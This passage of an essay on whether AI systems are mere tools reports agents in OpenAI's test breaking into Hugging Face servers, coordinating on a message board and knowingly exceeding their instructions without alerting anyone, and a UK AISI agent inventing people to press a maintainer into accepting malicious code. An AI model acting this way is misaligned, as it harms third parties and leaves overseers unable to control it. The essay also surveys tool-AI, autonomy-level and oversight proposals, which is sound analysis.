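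Mueller's boat also collected points in a way its designers had not intended, but it could only go in circles. OpenAI's agents could act on other computers, so breaking into Hugging Face became an instrumental goal, a possible way to get a better score. Agents were also more likely to end up on the message board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

This explanation depends on OpenAI's own review, because the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers examine whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs.

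The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain by their scores. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the test. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to make such a sacrifice, but it had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify it. It hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer, and a drive to survive would have been a good reason to refuse.

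OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to be working alone. If so, this aim also came from training, though nobody had intended it to apply here. This was the closest the incident came to autonomy of ends, because some agents put an aim no person had assigned above the one they had been given. But that was a small step if they thought they could no longer succeed at their own task.

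A few agents questioned what they were doing. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. Most of those that noticed a problem carried on. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Kantian autonomy requires an agent to act on good reasons as well as recognise them, and these agents fell well short of that standard.

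### Who directed the agents, and who could have stopped them

The claim that AI systems are no more dangerous than calculators assumes that current machines act only on human direction. OpenAI's staff set the task, switched off the filters and let the agents run for days. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled it out. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." So the assumption holds for the original task but not for the attack.

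In the transcripts, agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. The transcripts therefore do not support a heading in early coverage by Fortune (2026), which said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Under that heading, Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His description still seems fair, as at least one agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

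People had several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to agents using a message board, but those on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the shared system, and the next day investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The company says incident-response leaders did not yet appreciate the message board's significance.

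Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, after agents had also attacked its own research systems, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It then stopped the tests and began shutting down the models. OpenAI could have shut them down at any time, but like Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia, it lacked the information it needed to act.

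The agents could have supplied that information. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in the transcripts where an agent considered alerting a person, and none where it tried. One agent noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. A human contractor who gave that excuse would probably lose his job, although nobody had made reporting part of the agent's task.

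### The UK institute's findings

Later that month, agents also attacked real targets during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, so the share of runs affected, about 8%, is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

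In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that anyone came to harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. By contrast, the OpenAI agents had mostly tried to deceive software.

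The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had also switched off the filters and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain this behavior.

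The institute concludes that the agents were trying to complete the task and that deception was a by-product. The agents may not always have known that the people were real. This affects whether their behaviour should be called deceitful, but if the maintainer had approved the malicious code, it would have been in his project either way.

Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, much faster than OpenAI had reacted. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the institute admits it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

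### Bad settings or bad aims

Many security specialists saw the Hugging Face intrusion as a failure of ordinary precautions. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were not. It recommends established precautions, such as isolating anything that runs code and giving each account as little access as possible. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. LeCun's remark about leaky sandboxes reflects the same view.

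They are right that people made serious mistakes. If staff had stopped the run in June and kept the tests closed until they understood the message board, Hugging Face would probably have been safe, whatever the agents were pursuing. OpenAI's later experiments also show that settings matter a lot. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software from its products, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.

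But those experiments also suggest that the tendency was in the models and that the settings reduced it. A hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents, especially if one agent that succeeds can tell the others how. Agents that find unknown weaknesses, as these did, are also harder to isolate.

OpenAI accepts part of this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company's technical report adds that the incident was an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents all at once. The British case casts some doubt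 on this, because it happened within weeks, mostly with another company's model, and some of the agents had solvable tasks. However, the two tests shared some conditions, including hard problems and disabled filters.

One of the three independent investigators takes a darker view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. The investigator calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. The incident shows that agents can do real damage in pursuit of something as trivial as a test score. It can't show that no more warnings will come, and the British incident became public the same month.

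The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), presumably after the kind of genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Samuel denied that a machine is a genie, because it has no will. But a machine can behave like Schneier's genie without having a will, and according to OpenAI's account, the company's own training had instilled the habits behind this conduct.

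People on both sides could agree that outsiders need better access. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. He wanted AI companies to allow the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and thought the law might have to require it for serious incidents. The UK institute has said it intends to have METR review the institute's own case, but the two were still working out what the review would cover when the institute published its findings.

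## Proposals to keep AI a tool by limiting its autonomy

A person normally reads a calculator's answer before acting on it, but OpenAI's agents ran commands against Hugging Face without anyone reading them first. Some researchers want to build systems that advise people but do not act, so that a person still reads the machine's answer before acting on it, even when the machine is far more intelligent.

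### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his assessment of a charity that hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent machine a safe goal. He thought such a machine would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results. He preferred "tool AI", such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

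In his account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation but do different things with the result.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action would best achieve a given result | Explain the calculation to the user |
| Agent | Calculate which action would best achieve a given result | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky argued that a tool may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong route first, but has no reason to trick anyone, because neither step involves getting the user to accept the advice. He also believed that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all the software that existed then.

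They can still do so in a language-model agent. If nothing executes the agent's commands, it becomes a chatbot that suggests them. His point about trickery is weaker now. Google Maps scores routes by distance and traffic, but developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like, and people sometimes prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one.

Having a person carry out the actions an AI chooses may also change very little. AlphaGo was a tool in Karnofsky's sense because Aja Huang placed its stones, but the games would have gone the same way if a robot arm had placed them.

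### Gwern's reply

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will build agents anyway, because agents are more useful and will also be more intelligent. Branwen argues that people who use Google Maps really want to arrive "without doing any driving", rather than to get good directions.

The economic part of the argument is that the person becomes the slowest step as computers get faster. Suppose a computer spends nine minutes on a task and a person spends one minute checking the result. If the computer becomes ten times faster, the task takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 minutes, and more than half of that is checking. A competitor who skips the check finishes twice as many tasks. The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to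 Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The second part concerns learning. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a program that learns only from records of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. A program that controls the arm can try its best guess and use the result to improve the next one. Gwern makes the same point about AlphaGo's games against itself.

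This second argument weakens Karnofsky's proposal less than the first. Many of the choices Gwern counts as actions, such as which part of a picture to examine for longer, are internal to the computation, and AlphaGo's self-play affected only simulated boards. A company could train a program by letting it act in a simulation, then use it only for advice. That is harder for tasks like running a business, which nobody can simulate as exactly as a game of Go.

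*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same question, describes a further difficulty that arises when someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources he controls. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. If he refuses, he has to settle for a plan he knows is worse.

Karnofsky replied to the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good answer to the Institute, but it means that tool AI is safe only if someone can prevent other people from building agents.

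### What people give up at each level

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls, and would allow some agents and rule out others. Its four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
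|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions the program can use |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing by design |

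Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle complaints. As a simple processor, the model drafts a reply for a clerk. As a router, it sends each complaint to the refunds desk or the repairs desk. With a tool call, it fills in the amount on a refund order. A multi-step agent looks up the purchase, issues the refund, writes to the customer and decides when the case is closed. A fully autonomous agent could also write a new program that changes the shop's accounts, even though nobody gave it a function for that.

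To connect these levels with risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and grouped them under 14 values. They then reasoned about how giving agents more control would affect each value. They conclude that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. Efficiency can rise or fall, since an accurate agent saves time but an inaccurate one can leave a chain of errors to fix. False information is a risk even at the lowest level, because it comes from the underlying model.

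Their clearest reason for drawing a line at the top level is security. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the system can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A system that writes and runs its own code may find a way out that they did not foresee, and OpenAI's agents later did roughly this.

The rest of the analysis relies on judgment, since Mitchell and colleagues did not count accidents at each level. They also find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, which is hard to accept if the category includes every coding agent that writes and runs a program. They may mean only agents that can do this without any limits. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which can be true only under a narrower definition like this.

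### What is left for the user to do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this separately from how capable the agent is. To illustrate, they take one agent with a fixed set of tools, give it one request, to explain generative AI's effect on the American economy, and describe five ways it could work:

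1. The user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for searches and summaries.
2. The user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but asks for opinions and preferences.
4. The user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
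5. The user is an observer, who can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch.

On a reasonable reading, the two scales place familiar machines as follows.

| | Scale of Mitchell and colleagues | User's role for Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Below the scale, since it has no trained model | Operator |
| Chatbot that only writes text | Simple processor | Operator |
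| Coding agent that asks before every command | Fully autonomous, if it can write and run any code | Operator or collaborator |
| Coding agent that runs without asking | Fully autonomous, if it can write and run any code | Approver, or observer if the user can only stop it |

A coding agent that asks its user before acting is classified differently on the two scales, because Mitchell and colleagues look at what the agent could do and Feng and colleagues at what its user has to do. A buyer needs to know both classifications, since a single change of settings can let the same agent act unsupervised.

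Feng and colleagues also describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. They would call it highly autonomous if it did many sums in the background without supervision, but would say it has little agency, meaning little capacity to carry out its intentions. It is probably harmless unless someone uses its answers to control a device such as an infusion pump.

They propose that an outside body should test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level at which each may operate. The tester would first run the agent without help, then offer increasing help until it succeeded often enough. This may not measure the right thing, because a badly made agent that never asks for help would fail the first round and miss the top rating, although it runs unsupervised. Developers would also have to renew the certificate whenever they changed the agent's tools or surroundings, and many agents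 change often. Companies could use the levels without certificates, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already adopts them to help firms rate the agents they build for their own use.

Approvers can also become careless. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" and point out that an agent which can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

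### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very little ability to affect the world and no preference between outcomes. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which is uncertain about what people want, a Scientist AI would be uncertain only about what is true.

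It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available observations. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. Each theory counts in proportion to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the observations if the theory is true

so a theory counts for more if it is short and fits the evidence.

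Suppose the assistant on Etzioni's laptop proposes to delete his large dataset, and its software first asks a Scientist AI whether this would do serious harm. One theory is that nobody needs the dataset. The other is that its owner needs it and has no backup. Both fit the records on the laptop equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state, so it gets a quarter of the weight. The probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2. If deletion is harmless on the first theory and seriously harmful on the second, the probability of harm is

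0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have reported no danger. If Etzioni had set a limit of 1%, the software would block the deletion. Bengio and colleagues call this use a guardrail, and it is their short-term plan. They would build it by further training an existing language model to generate explanations and estimate how badly an action could turn out.

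In the long term, Bengio and colleagues would train a new system from scratch. The world model would learn to produce theories in proportion to their weights, and the inference machine would train on artificial examples that the world model generated. Any question has only one correct probability, given the theories and the evidence, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. A real system would only approximate this. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to improve the approximation, but they think it makes today's agents riskier.

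The system would also have to separate what people say from what is true. A language model that has read "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such sentences. A Scientist AI would record that someone wrote the sentence and separately assess whether the writer was right, mistaken or lying. Publishing a prediction about an election could change the result, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist.

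Their paper sets out a research plan rather than a finished machine. They acknowledge that the training methods have so far worked only on short theories in specialised fields, and that nobody has shown how to scale the methods up.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A person could ask a Scientist AI what a competent agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the same automatically. Together, the program and the Scientist AI would pursue the goal, even though the Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own.

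Bengio and colleagues accept that users could do this, even by accident. They propose that another copy of the Scientist AI check every question and answer, and withhold any answer whose probability of causing harm is too high. This protects people only while the operator leaves the check on, and OpenAI switched off its own filters to see what its agents could do. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot solve the problem and that laws and treaties are also needed.

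The proposal could still be useful despite this objection. If the design worked, the machine would not look for ways around a safeguard unless somebody set it a goal and acted on its answers. That would prevent accidents in which a system acquires an unwanted goal during training, as OpenAI says its agents did. It would do much less to stop people from building an agent on purpose.

### How much autonomy users give agents

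Many people do want an AI agent that works on its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, worked for customers in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

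By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

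That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it, which would make those who remained look more trusting. The figures also don't measure how many users were watching during the turns they did not interrupt.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions that its models took through other companies' software. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and found that Claude sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't, so the true share of actions without a person is probably higher than 27%. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%), although mistakes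 in complex tasks are usually harder to spot.

Claude Code sometimes limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking when unsure is useful, but OpenAI's agents were often sure that they were exceeding their instructions and carried on.

### Whether limits can last

Demand has continued to grow. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. It also reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies build agents because their users want them, and that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave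 more like agents anyway. If so, developers have less freedom to choose a system's level of autonomy than Feng and colleagues suppose.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because it thinks they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a rough calculation partly supports it. If an agent takes 500 actions and each approval takes five seconds, the user spends about 42 minutes approving them, and few people would read the last hundred requests carefully. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible and only those need approval, the user reviews four requests in 20 seconds.

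Such a rule depends on recognising the actions that matter, which Feng and colleagues warn is difficult. Mitchell and colleagues add that steps that are safe on their own can cause harm in combination. An agent that copies a file may be making a backup or stealing private data.

Limits on access depend less on the user's patience in reviewing requests. A shop can give its agent an account that cannot issue refunds above £50, so a person must issue larger ones even if the user habitually clicks "approve". This may fail against an agent that can find unknown flaws in software, as OpenAI's did, but it puts very little burden on an honest business.

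The pressure to remove limits will also differ between jobs. Programmers can let an agent run and test its work afterwards, which makes supervision easy. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, so trust may grow more slowly there. But the more effort checking takes, the more an employer gains by skipping it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

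A law that applied to every firm would at least stop careful firms from losing business to careless ones in the same country. It would not bind competitors abroad, and the talks in Geneva have shown how slowly governments agree on limits even for weapons.
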